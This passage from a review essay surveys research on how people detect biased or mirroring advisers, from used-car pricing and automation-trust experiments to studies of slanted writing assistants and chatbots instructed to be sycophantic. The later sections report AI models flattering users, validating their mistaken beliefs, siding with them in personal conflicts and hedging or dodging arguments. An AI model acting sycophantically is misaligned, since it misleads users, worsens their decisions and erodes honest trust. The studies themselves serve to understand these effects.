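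That inference is sensible when the source has a fixed leaning, but it could mislead someone who mistakes a mirroring source for a fixed one. Suppose a chatbot gives way to anyone who pushes. A user who thinks it is honest but a little set in its views would take its change of mind as evidence that their argument was good, when a bad argument would have worked just as well. The experiments did not test this case.

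### Correcting for a bias that people know about

A listener who finds a source biased still has to decide how far to correct what it says. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, measured this correction in dollars. Students estimated the value of imaginary used cars from a standard guide price, an estimate by someone who had inspected the car, or both. Inspectors were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or independent, and ranged from ordinary drivers to expert mechanics. Birnbaum and Stegner told the students that the seller's friend might emphasize the car's good points and the buyer's friend its bad ones.

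The students did correct for the bias, and in the right direction. When 70 of them judged a car's fair price, a $500 estimate counted as about $502 if it came from an independent inspector, $459 from the seller's friend and $538 from the buyer's friend. Birnbaum and Stegner inferred these figures by fitting a model to the students' answers. In simplified form, it is

judged value = [*G* + *w*(*E* + *b*)] / (1 + *w*),

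where *G* is the guide price, *E* is the inspector's estimate, *b* is the correction for bias and *w* is the weight of the inspector's estimate relative to the guide price. The full model adds a slight pull towards the judge's first impression.

In the model, students correct an estimate for bias before averaging it with the guide price, as if thinking "the seller's friend said $500, so that means about $460". The owner of a faulty bathroom scale should treat its readings the same way. The model also implies that bias matters more in an expert, because the expert's corrected estimate gets more weight. Suppose the guide price is $450 and an expert mechanic says $700. The fitted values give a fair price of about $645 if the mechanic is the buyer's friend and $592 if he or she is the seller's friend, a gap of $53. If the inspector is an ordinary driver, the gap is only $27. The students' answers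 followed this pattern in all five experiments, and two rival models failed to predict it.

Students shifted biased experts' estimates to correct for the bias, and also gave them less weight than independent experts' estimates. In the fair-price task, an independent expert's estimate had more than four times the weight of the guide price, and a biased expert's had less than three times. Giving a biased estimate less weight discards some of the information that the shift recovers, which makes sense if the listener isn't sure how large the bias is.

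Students corrected less for a source's bias when it suited the side they were advising. In the fifth experiment, 60 students each judged the same cars in three roles, as a neutral assessor, the buyer's adviser and the seller's adviser. They took about $35 off an estimate by the seller's friend when neutral and $34 when advising the buyer, but only $15 when advising the seller. They added $20 to an estimate by the buyer's friend when neutral, $24 when advising the seller and $9 when advising the buyer. Birnbaum and Stegner suggest that people see a source who shares their point of view as less biased.

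If this holds more generally, people correct least for a source that always takes their side, as a mirroring source does. The evidence is only suggestive. The students played assigned roles, and Birnbaum and Stegner note that the answers given for buyers and sellers may have been opening bids in a negotiation. The cars were also imaginary, so nobody can say whether $35 was too much or too little.

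In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. Participants saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, but advisers who had a better look helped them. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers gained from high estimates learned of this incentive. The researchers concluded that people generally discount biased advice too little, even after the adviser has disclosed the conflict of interest.

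Disclosure also made the advice worse. Advisers who had disclosed their interest felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, and they had a strategic reason to do so because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Suppose an adviser adds $4 to the true value when the conflict is secret and $8 when it is disclosed. A listener who accepts the advice in full before disclosure estimates $4 too high, and one who subtracts $3 after disclosure estimates $5 too high. The listener has corrected for the bias in the right direction but is still worse off than before the disclosure.

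People discount biased advice too little partly because a number, once heard, pulls their estimates towards it even when they have reason to distrust it. A follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), again found too little discounting, but also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. The comparison shows them how large the bias is, which they would have to guess from the disclosure alone.

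Other experiments have found that disclosure works better than this. Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some researchers think feedback, sanctions and social norms prevent the harmful effects in real life. Cain and Banker are sceptical, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts are still dangerous in settings such as medicine. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, people seem to respond well to an obvious reporting bias. But a doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment they profit from has a knowledge bias, and the patient can't tell from a disclosure how much that bias has distorted the advice.

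Only part of this applies to chatbots. A notice on a website doesn't lead the model to exaggerate, so the advice itself need not get worse. But users could well discount the advice too little, and the experiment with warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot found something similar.

### Who sees through flattery

People who receive conflicted advice about the coins want the truth, but someone who receives a compliment may prefer not to examine it too closely. Psychologists use the term *ingratiation* for the deliberate use of praise, agreement or favours to win someone's liking. Their experiments often compare the target of ingratiation with an observer.

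*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the person. The effects depended partly on how transparent the attempt was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

*Opinion conformity*, or agreeing with the target's views, is the tactic closest to user-mirroring error. According to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post that summarizes Gordon's figures, it had an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for flattery. This means that about 59% of people whose views were echoed would give a more favourable judgement than the average person whose views were not. The post also reports that transparent attempts were less effective but still had some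 effect. Laboratory studies found much larger effects than field studies, where the average was negative. This difference disappeared once Gordon allowed for transparency, which suggests that colleagues who know each other spot ingratiation more easily than strangers in a laboratory do.

Peck and Levashina's more recent analysis, *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (2017), gives separate figures for targets and observers. They pooled 18 articles on the tactics people use to make a good impression at work, and measured the correlation between candidates' use of these tactics and their interview ratings.

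| Tactics | Rating by the interviewer (95% interval) | Rating by an observer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All tactics | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Flattery, agreement and similar tactics aimed at the interviewer | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.33) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |

The tactics swayed interviewers more than twice as much as they swayed observers, but the ranges overlap and only eight of the results came from observers. The observers' range for flattery and agreement is entirely above zero, so observing appears to weaken the influence without removing it.

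Researchers explain the gap in different ways. Peck and Levashina attribute it to mental workload, because an interviewer must ask questions, listen and judge at once. They suggest having one person ask the questions and another do the rating. Roos Vonk's experiments, published in 2002, point to vanity. According to the summary of this line of work in *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), people judge flatterers kindly because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves, while observers don't get that pleasure and are quicker to suspect a motive. For chatbot users, rereading a flattering answer later might ease the mental workload but would do little about vanity. Showing the conversation to someone else could help with both.

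Rogers and colleagues studied how observers judge a boss who rewards flatterers. In seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants, observers often concluded that the boss had naively fallen for the flattery, and thought the boss less competent. Observers tend to assume that any sensible person would see what they see. The same assumption may lead people to think that a flattering chatbot could never fool them.

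However, suspicious observers are not necessarily accurate. Rogers and colleagues count praise as flattery whenever its purpose is personal gain, "whether accurate or not", so an observer can be right about the motive and wrong to dismiss the compliment. Someone who distrusts all praise will detect every flatterer but also mistake every honest admirer for one. Observers may also dislike a compliment for reasons unrelated to its truth. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people who watch someone else receive praise spontaneously compare themselves with that person, which affects their reaction even when the praise seems sincere. Envy may therefore explain some of the gap between targets and observers.

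People who recognize flattery can still be influenced by it. Scientific American reports that even obviously manipulative compliments are remarkably effective. In experiments that Chan and Sengupta published in 2010, people read a shop's leaflet that praised their sense of fashion. They thought less of the shop when they considered its motive, but their immediate reaction to it remained favourable.

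### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Flattery works on people's feelings, but a mirroring source can also gain trust from people who are only trying to judge it fairly. Without outcome feedback, they have to compare its answers with their own, and they naturally look at the questions where they feel most certain. If you are sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia and an adviser says Sydney, you will trust the adviser less on other matters too.

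Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung tested this habit in a 2021 paper. Participants made simple visual judgements, said how confident they were, heard a simulated adviser's judgement and could then change their minds. Only some were told whether they had been right. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people without feedback trust an adviser more when the adviser agrees with them and less when the adviser disagrees, and that both effects are strongest when people feel sure of their own judgement.

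The habit worked well when the advisers' judgements were independent of the participants' own, and people learned which advisers were more accurate with or without feedback. When the judgements were correlated, so that both tended to make the same mistakes, trust without feedback became distorted in the ways the hypothesis predicts.

A calculation shows why confidence is a useful guide to independent sources but a bad guide to mirroring ones. Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions. The user feels sure about 50 of them and gets 90% of those right, then guesses on the other 50 and gets half right.

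| Source | Overall accuracy | Agreement when the user is sure | Agreement when the user is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and perfect | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Independent and good | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Independent and poor | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Always repeats the user | 70% | 100% | 100% |

All three independent sources agree with the user's guesses half of the time, so that agreement gives no information about them. Agreement with the user's sure answers ranks them correctly, so the user is right to pay attention to it. But the same method ranks the echo first, above a perfect source, because the echo agrees even on the five questions where the user is sure and wrong, while the perfect source loses trust for correcting those mistakes.

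Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found the same habit in people working with a machine. In their three randomized experiments, also published in 2021, people made predictions with the help of a machine-learning model when they had little or no information about its performance. When they had none, they relied more on the model if it had agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. How much this mattered also depended on how confident they were in the cases where they and the model disagreed. The influence of agreement changed once people learned the model's overall accuracy.

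A source with consistent errors benefits from this habit only when users share its misconceptions, while a source that mirrors its users benefits with all of them. The mirroring source's advantage may be greatest on the errors users hold most firmly, if people state their firmest beliefs most plainly and so give it the clearest cues.

### Which steps of detection the studies measured

Most of these experiments gave people the information that a chatbot user lacks. Birnbaum and Stegner's students knew which way each inspector leaned, Cain and colleagues' participants learned of the conflict when it was disclosed, and Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's readers knew about the lawyer's past or the audience. Nobody had to notice a wrong answer or work out a pattern from several. The studies measured how much people discounted what they were told, and only the coin jars had a true value that could show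 whether people discounted enough.

The flattery studies mostly recorded how people rated or liked the flatterer. Observers might give a low rating because they noticed an error, but also out of envy or a general distrust of praise. Targets who gave a high rating may still have noticed something wrong.

Pescetelli and Yeung studied learning over repeated encounters, but their participants learned only how far to trust each adviser. That is less than learning an adviser's error pattern, because a person can know that an adviser is right 80% of the time without knowing which answers to overrule.

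## Experiments with machines that err in a fixed way

Experimenters can't easily give a human adviser a precise and lasting fault, but they can build one into a machine. They can then test whether people notice the errors and learn their pattern without help, which most studies of human advisers did not do. People have often coped with a fixed error when they could see the result of each decision, but when they couldn't, many made the same error themselves.

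### A milk plant with a faulty pump

Some of the best-known experiments used a simulated dairy. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked people to supervise a plant whose automatic controls sometimes had faults. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation to repeat the experiment. The operator must heat raw milk to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Milk that is too cool goes back to be reheated and milk that is too hot burns, so the operator has to balance flow and heat. The operator can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and rates their trust in the controller after each run.

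In some sessions the pump had a constant fault and delivered 10% more milk than the target. In others it had a variable fault and missed the target by a random amount, typically about 2%. With a target of 50 units, the constant fault produces 55 and the variable one usually produces between 48 and 52. The constant error is much larger, but an operator who understands it can remove it by setting the target to about 45.5 units, while no setting removes the variable error.

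In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. They explain that trust can develop despite a systematic fault if operators can find a way to work around it. Trust recovers after a temporary failure, but if the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it.

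*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran a similar plant for 50 trials after training, and the pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Jieun Lee notes that trust recovered while a fault continued, but not to its earlier level.

However, an operator whose trust recovers may have stopped looking for the fault rather than learned it, since Muir and Moray found that people monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. They also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even when it did not affect the plant's performance.

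Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, failed to replicate another part of the 1996 study. Muir and Moray had concluded that trust depends at first on faith in the machine's future performance, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. This disagreement is about the order in which trust develops and provides no direct evidence about constant faults.

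Jieun Lee's thesis tested every combination of three pump conditions (accurate, constant fault and variable fault) and three display conditions (accurate, constant error and variable error). Twelve students took part, and nine remained in the analysis. The type of pump fault had no significant overall effect on trust. Average trust was about 76 out of 100 with the constant fault and 80 with the variable one, the reverse of the order in Lee and See's review. The students also successfully pasteurized less of the milk with the constant fault (91% against 95%). Their trust rose over successive runs when the pump was accurate or had the variable fault, but it did not clearly rise with the constant fault, which was the one they could have learned to correct.

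The display results were closer to the original claim. Trust averaged 83 with an accurate display, 75 when the readings were wrong by random amounts, and 79 when they were always 10% too high. The average of 79 was not significantly lower than the 83 for the accurate display.

Nine people are too few to overturn the earlier finding. But the pump's constant fault was also about five times as large as its variable one, so its size may have lowered trust while its predictability raised it. A large regular error does more harm than a small irregular one until someone corrects it, and Lee's students may not have corrected it.

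### Skewed aim and scattered aim

A fair comparison of the two kinds of error requires machines that are equally good at the task. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) used such machines in a game based on *Missile Command*, in which players shoot down missiles before they hit a row of cities. A computer agent moved the crosshair towards each missile, but only the player could fire, and the player could take over the aiming at any time.

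Thirty people played with five agents. Two agents had a skewed aim, which was always off in the same diagonal direction, such as above and to the right. This direction was chosen at random for each player. Two others had a scattered aim with no preferred direction. Each pair had one accurate agent, which hit about 70% of the missiles in simulations without a human player, and one inaccurate agent, which hit about 30%. The fifth agent aimed perfectly. Players also completed a session without any agent.

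| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds the player aimed, per 90-second round | Workload rating | Trust, from 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25 | not reported | not applicable |
| Accurate, skewed | 82% | 5 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Accurate, scattered | 72% | 11 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Inaccurate, skewed | 60% | 24 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate, scattered | 58% | 28 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

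With the accurate agents, a predictable error helped on every measure. Players destroyed ten more missiles in every hundred when the aim was skewed than when it was scattered. They also relied on the skewed agent more, taking over the aiming for half as long. They found the game less demanding and reported more trust.

Most of this advantage disappeared with the inaccurate agents. The skewed one was slightly less tiring to play with, but players destroyed about as many missiles with either agent and did no better than when they played alone. They had equally little trust in both, so a predictable error did not make up for a poor hit rate. This may be because the skewed agents' shots also scattered randomly, and the inaccurate one's scattered more widely, so a player who knew that a shot would land too high and to the right still wouldn't know by how much.

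None of these measures shows directly that players detected the skew. The questionnaires covered trust and workload, but not which way the aim was off. The higher hit rate suggests that players learned to compensate, perhaps with small, quick nudges. But the agents were matched for accuracy only when playing alone, so a skewed aim may simply have been easier to combine with a human's timing.

The game also gave players an unusually good chance to learn, because each player faced roughly 150 missiles with each agent in four and a half minutes and saw where every shot exploded.

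### Learning and being told where a system fails

Few people get so much practice with a system that advises them, but someone else can study and describe its errors. Lee and See cite research in which people were willing to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested this approach in 2023 with 225 participants, who identified fake reviews, satellite images or birds with the help of an AI. Some participants received short descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could improve people's accuracy by helping them spot the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate than they were. Participants didn't have to discover a pattern in the AI's performance themselves, but someone had to find one before it could be described. Daronnat and colleagues mention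 an earlier experiment in which information about an agent's errors improved performance but could quickly overload people.

The pattern also has to be simple enough to use. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested their ideas about error boundaries in a game in which people decided whether objects from an assembly line were defective. An AI advised the players, who learned after each decision whether they had been right. The human-AI teams did worse when the rule behind the AI's errors was more complicated or when the errors followed it less reliably.

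People can sometimes spot a pattern without any feedback if they already know enough about the subject. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, showed people a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that most influenced each classification. In one condition, the program always treated the word "recommend" as a sign of a negative review. In another, it misread different words each time.

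Participants saw only four examples, yet those who saw the repeated mistake were less willing to recommend the program than those who saw random errors, and they more often gave the highlighted words as their reason. In a second experiment with two programs, fewer people chose the more accurate one when its explanations repeated the "recommend" mistake than when their errors were random. Participants knew that "recommend" is usually a compliment, so they could judge the explanation without learning whether the verdict on the film was right. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between repeated and random errors, so a study that measured only trust would have missed this evidence that people detected the repeated mistake.

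People who know where a system fails can still discount answers they should trust. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. Participants were given a useful rule for the easy crop, to concentrate on wind speed and ignore temperature, but had to work out the hard crop for themselves.

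An AI could make either prediction for them. They first studied 20 examples of its predictions and errors, then made 10 practice predictions and saw the right answer after each. In the 10 rounds that counted for money, they decided for each crop whether to use their own prediction or delegate to the AI, without seeing the right answers or the AI's predictions.

Some participants had an AI that was as good as possible on both crops. Others had one that was equally good on the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one. Those errors should not have affected whether people delegated the easy crop, but they delegated it less often when the AI erred on the hard one. The share fell from 46% to 35% when the extra errors were large and affected half of the AI's predictions, and from 52% to 41% when they were moderate and affected all of them. This was a serious mistake, because the AI's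 predictions for the easy crop were typically off by about 3 units and the participants' own by 8 or 9.

Errors on the easy crop had a different effect. When the AI made moderate errors in every prediction for that crop, people delegated the hard crop to it more often (82% against 71%), which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. When it made larger errors in half of those predictions, delegation of the hard crop did not change significantly.

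Distrust spread from one crop to another, much as it spread between functions in the dairy experiment. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. People may treat an AI that makes two kinds of prediction as one component. A chatbot answers questions on every subject in the same voice, so a consistent error about planets could make people trust it less on medicine, where the distrust might not be deserved.

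Participants also couldn't correct a regular error by subtracting it, because in the paid rounds they could only accept the AI's prediction unseen or reject it. There was some evidence that, on the easy crop, steady moderate errors put them off the AI more than occasional large ones of the same average size. If people can't adjust the advice, regular errors may only remind them that it is often wrong.

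### When nobody shows the right answer

Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course unnoticed for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. The crew got no unmistakable feedback until the grounding, when it was too late to learn from it.

In a 2023 paper, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute studied how humans inherit AI biases. In three experiments, participants sorted images of tissue samples as if diagnosing a disease. Some had help from an AI that gave good advice on most samples but always got one kind wrong, and they often followed its mistaken advice. When they later classified samples without the AI, they still made the same mistakes more often than people who had never used it.

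These participants learned a false rule from the repeated error, when they might have learned to distrust the AI. People who worked alone classified the same samples more accurately, so the images contained the information participants needed. The AI's errors also had a clear pattern, so neither the difficulty of the task nor the lack of a pattern can explain why participants missed it. But nothing happened after a wrong diagnosis to draw their attention to the mistake.

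Looking at what people do after the AI is gone also avoids a difficulty in measuring reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that a researcher can't tell whether people relied on advice that matched their first answer. Overreliance becomes visible when someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. Once Vicente and Matute had taken the AI away, any extra errors of the kind it made had to come from what people had learned from it earlier.

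Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot compared a biased algorithm with a noisy one in a series of experiments published in 2024. In one, participants watched a cloud of moving dots, estimated what percentage were moving to the right, and then saw an algorithm's estimate. The biased algorithm consistently overestimated the percentage, while the noisy one made errors of about the same size in both directions. A third algorithm was accurate.

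People who worked with the biased algorithm came to overestimate the percentage themselves. The noisy algorithm did not cause this bias, and the accurate one made people more accurate. Participants also reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their judgements by a similar amount.

This reverses the result of the missile game, where a skewed error did less harm than a scattered one. An example shows how both can happen. Suppose the true percentage is always 50 and a person moves a fifth of the way towards whatever an adviser says. An adviser who always says 75 shifts the person's answers from 50 to 55. One who says 75 half the time and 25 the other half shifts half the answers to 55 and half to 45, leaving the average at 50. If someone reveals the true percentage, the person can soon learn to subtract 25 from the first adviser's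 answers but can't correct the second adviser's. If no one reveals it, the first adviser does more lasting damage because its errors never cancel out.

Other experiments by Glickman and Sharot show how a small human bias can grow in this way. People who judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy chose "sad" about 53% of the time. An algorithm that learned from their answers chose it about 65% of the time. When new participants saw the algorithm's judgements, their own rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%. The algorithm's error was consistent, but it had begun as an error in people, and other people then adopted it.

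### Slanted assistants and fixed stances

A language model can consistently favour one view without making any obvious mistake. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. These participants wrote more in favour of that side and were more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

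Most participants didn't notice the assistant's slant. Only about one in ten noticed it when the assistant supported their own view. They were more likely to notice when it opposed their view, but even then more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. As one would expect with a fixed error, the people who noticed it were mainly those who already disagreed with it. Others who disagreed may have missed it because the suggestions were short and they were busy with their own sentences.

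In later experiments with 2,582 participants, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues again found that people's attitudes moved towards a slanted assistant's position and that most people were unaware of this. Telling participants about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions worked better, possibly because people could learn from them which cases to check. Someone who learns only that a writing assistant is biased has no separate answers to check and no measure of how far their own opinion has moved.

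Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied fixed stances in conversation. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or "gone too far", on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the participants then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough when it talked to one group, and that it had gone too far when it talked to another. For a third group, they gave it no position. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model.

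Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards the model's position after talking to the "not far enough" model, and 0.38 points after talking to the "too far" model. People who talked to the model without an assigned stance also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This suggests that the model leaned that way by default, although good arguments for that side may just be easier to find. For both this model and the "not far enough" model, the shift was larger among people who had initially disagreed. A model that echoed each person's views would have pushed people in different directions.

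The participants were poor judges of this influence too. They rated the conversations about equally persuasive in all three groups, although one stance had moved opinions two and a half times as far as the other. The model also argued differently for the two stances, offering evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. When defending "too far", it addressed the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed, and often hedged or changed the subject.

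The model could hold a fixed stance and still flatter people. Frantzi and colleagues looked for *social sycophancy*, meaning protecting a person's self-image through praise, agreement or criticism too soft to really challenge the person's view. They checked a second AI model's ratings against their own, then used it to rate the transcripts. The second model found social sycophancy in 98% of the conversations with no assigned stance and 87% of those with either stance.

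People who talked to a sycophantic model felt that it agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with how far their opinions moved. Someone could therefore move towards a view they had opposed and still feel that the model was on their side.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that sycophancy has no effect on opinions. Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned the stance but not the sycophancy, and only about one conversation in eleven lacked sycophancy, which left few for comparison. The estimated effect was close to zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44 points, wide enough to include an effect as large as that of the "too far" stance. Their measure of sycophancy was also mainly about manner. Experiments that compare chatbots built to agree with users and chatbots built to disagree with them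 are a better test of how mirroring affects beliefs.

Questions about feminism also have no agreed right answer, so a shift towards the model's stance isn't necessarily an error. The experiment shows how easily people adopt a model's fixed stance, but it can't show whether they would have learned to correct for consistently false answers.

### Does outcome feedback explain the difference?

The results so far suggest that feedback matters more than consistency. Players who saw their missiles explode did better with a skewed agent than with a scattered one, but people who estimated the movement of dots without learning the correct answers did worse with a biased algorithm than with a noisy one. If so, consistency makes an error more influential until people can see that it is an error, and easier to learn after that.

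But feedback doesn't guarantee learning. Operators in the replication of the dairy experiment could see how their plant was doing, but they did no better with a constant fault than with a variable one. Missile players got continual feedback about the inaccurate skewed agent and gained almost nothing from its regularity. In both cases, something made the fixed error less useful to know, such as its large size or the random scatter around it.

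People must also pay attention to the feedback they get. Lee and See describe experiments in which operators with several tasks overlooked failures of highly reliable automation, while people who had nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots overlooked failures too. Doing the job by hand for ten minutes made people substantially better at catching later failures. People who use a chatbot while writing a report or planning a trip are also doing several things at once.

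Feedback isn't always necessary, either. People knew film reviewers' language well enough to spot the misuse of "recommend", and Cabrera and colleagues' participants could use patterns that others had found. In these cases, as in the missile game, people had some evidence about the truth that didn't come from the machine. Vicente and Matute's participants had such evidence in the images, but many followed the AI anyway, so the evidence has to be hard to ignore as well as available.

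These comparisons also involve very different tasks. Aiming at a missile is a physical skill with an instant result, and people may learn to correct for a skewed aim without being able to describe it. Diagnosis and political opinion depend more on argument and authority. A stronger test would give people the same task with either a constant or a random error of equal size, and show only half of each group the right answers. If the feedback explanation is right, a constant error should do less harm than a random one when people see the answers, and more when they don't. Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment on advisers came close, since it varied feedback and found that feedback prevented distorted trust. But their advisers shared the participants' errors instead of having a separate fault that participants could learn.

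If the explanation is right, how quickly people learn depends on how often they find out the truth. Suppose a chatbot is always wrong about one topic that makes up 4% of a user's questions, and the user later learns the right answer to one question in twenty, regardless of topic. The user will discover an error on that topic about once in every 500 questions. Three errors might be enough to suspect a pattern, but discovering them would take about 1,500 questions, whereas a player in the missile game sees as many outcomes in about 45 minutes.

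## Experiments with chatbots that agree with the user

When a chatbot wrongly agrees with its user, the answer matches what the user already believes, so the user sees no sign of the error, unlike a player in the missile game, who could see every shot miss. To test how people cope with this, several groups of researchers have instructed chatbots to agree with users. People talk to these chatbots, usually for a few minutes, and the researchers compare the results with those from chatbots that correct their users, criticize them or behave normally.

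### Agreement that seems objective

Chatbots readily take the user's side in personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on how this affects the user. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a situation from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

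Compared with the critical replies, the sycophantic replies made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. The table gives the differences, measured on scales from 1 to 7.

| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

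People also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. They often called a sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

These comments don't show how many people mistook a repetition of their own view for an independent opinion, or whether the critical chatbot seemed less objective. Rathje and colleagues made that comparison in a 2025 study of political conversations. Their participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as biased, although the researchers had given both a slant. Users of Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant were also more likely to notice a slant when it went against their own view.

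*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that the agreeable chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' study left people with more extreme and more certain views, and with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that chatbots explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted political attitudes in that study, while standard models had no effect.

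Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with participants with one that opposed them, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from each. Criticism may have made participants less sure of themselves, even if flattery did little. The study had no neutral chatbot, and it found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral AI, which offers several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The effect in the title would be especially hard for users to notice, because someone who comes to find friends tiring can't trace the feeling to a particular wrong answer.

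### Worse results, similar ratings

Faulty computer programs have a correct answer that someone can look up, which personal conflicts and political questions rarely have. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues asked 24 novices, undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, to repair two prediction programs with four planted errors each. The novices had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used an agreeable chatbot for one and a less agreeable chatbot for the other.

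A separate language model with the solutions identified the misconceptions in a student's question and passed them to the chatbot. The less agreeable chatbot tended to correct these misconceptions, while the agreeable one had instructions to validate the student's beliefs. On questions without misconceptions, the two chatbots were about equally accurate.

With the less agreeable chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program and the fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They expressed mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally, but with the agreeable one they spent a much larger share of their time following advice that confirmed a mistake.

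Bo and colleagues then asked the students to compare the two chatbots. Twelve had noticed no difference, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two.

The students had outcome feedback because they could run the program and see its scores. They rated their improvement lower after using the agreeable chatbot, so they had noticed the poor result. But most did not attribute it to the chatbot, and some blamed their own questions. People can use outcome feedback to detect an adviser's errors only if they can separate the adviser's contribution from their own. This is especially difficult when the adviser has endorsed an idea they already had.

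One student rated the less agreeable chatbot as unreliable because it corrected the student's mistake. The student thought that a program with only six input features couldn't be overfitting, which means fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored the correction. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants similarly used agreement as a stand-in for accuracy.

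The size of the gap is uncertain because the study had 24 students, all from one university. The corrective chatbot also had access to the solutions, which made it better than an ordinary one would be. Students who used chatbots more often in daily life suffered less damage to their beliefs about the task, but they were no more likely to notice the sycophancy.

Naveed and Fain compared a wider range of behaviour in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with different instructions and one with none. They instructed the *objective* version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the *soft* version to validate users and disagree only gently, and the *hard* version to agree even at the expense of the facts. They first tested all four without human participants.

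| Version | Correct on general knowledge, with no user view stated | Correct on a truthfulness test, after repeated pressure to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% |
| No instructions | 54% | 60% |
| Soft | 54% | 45% |
| Hard | 54% | 9% |

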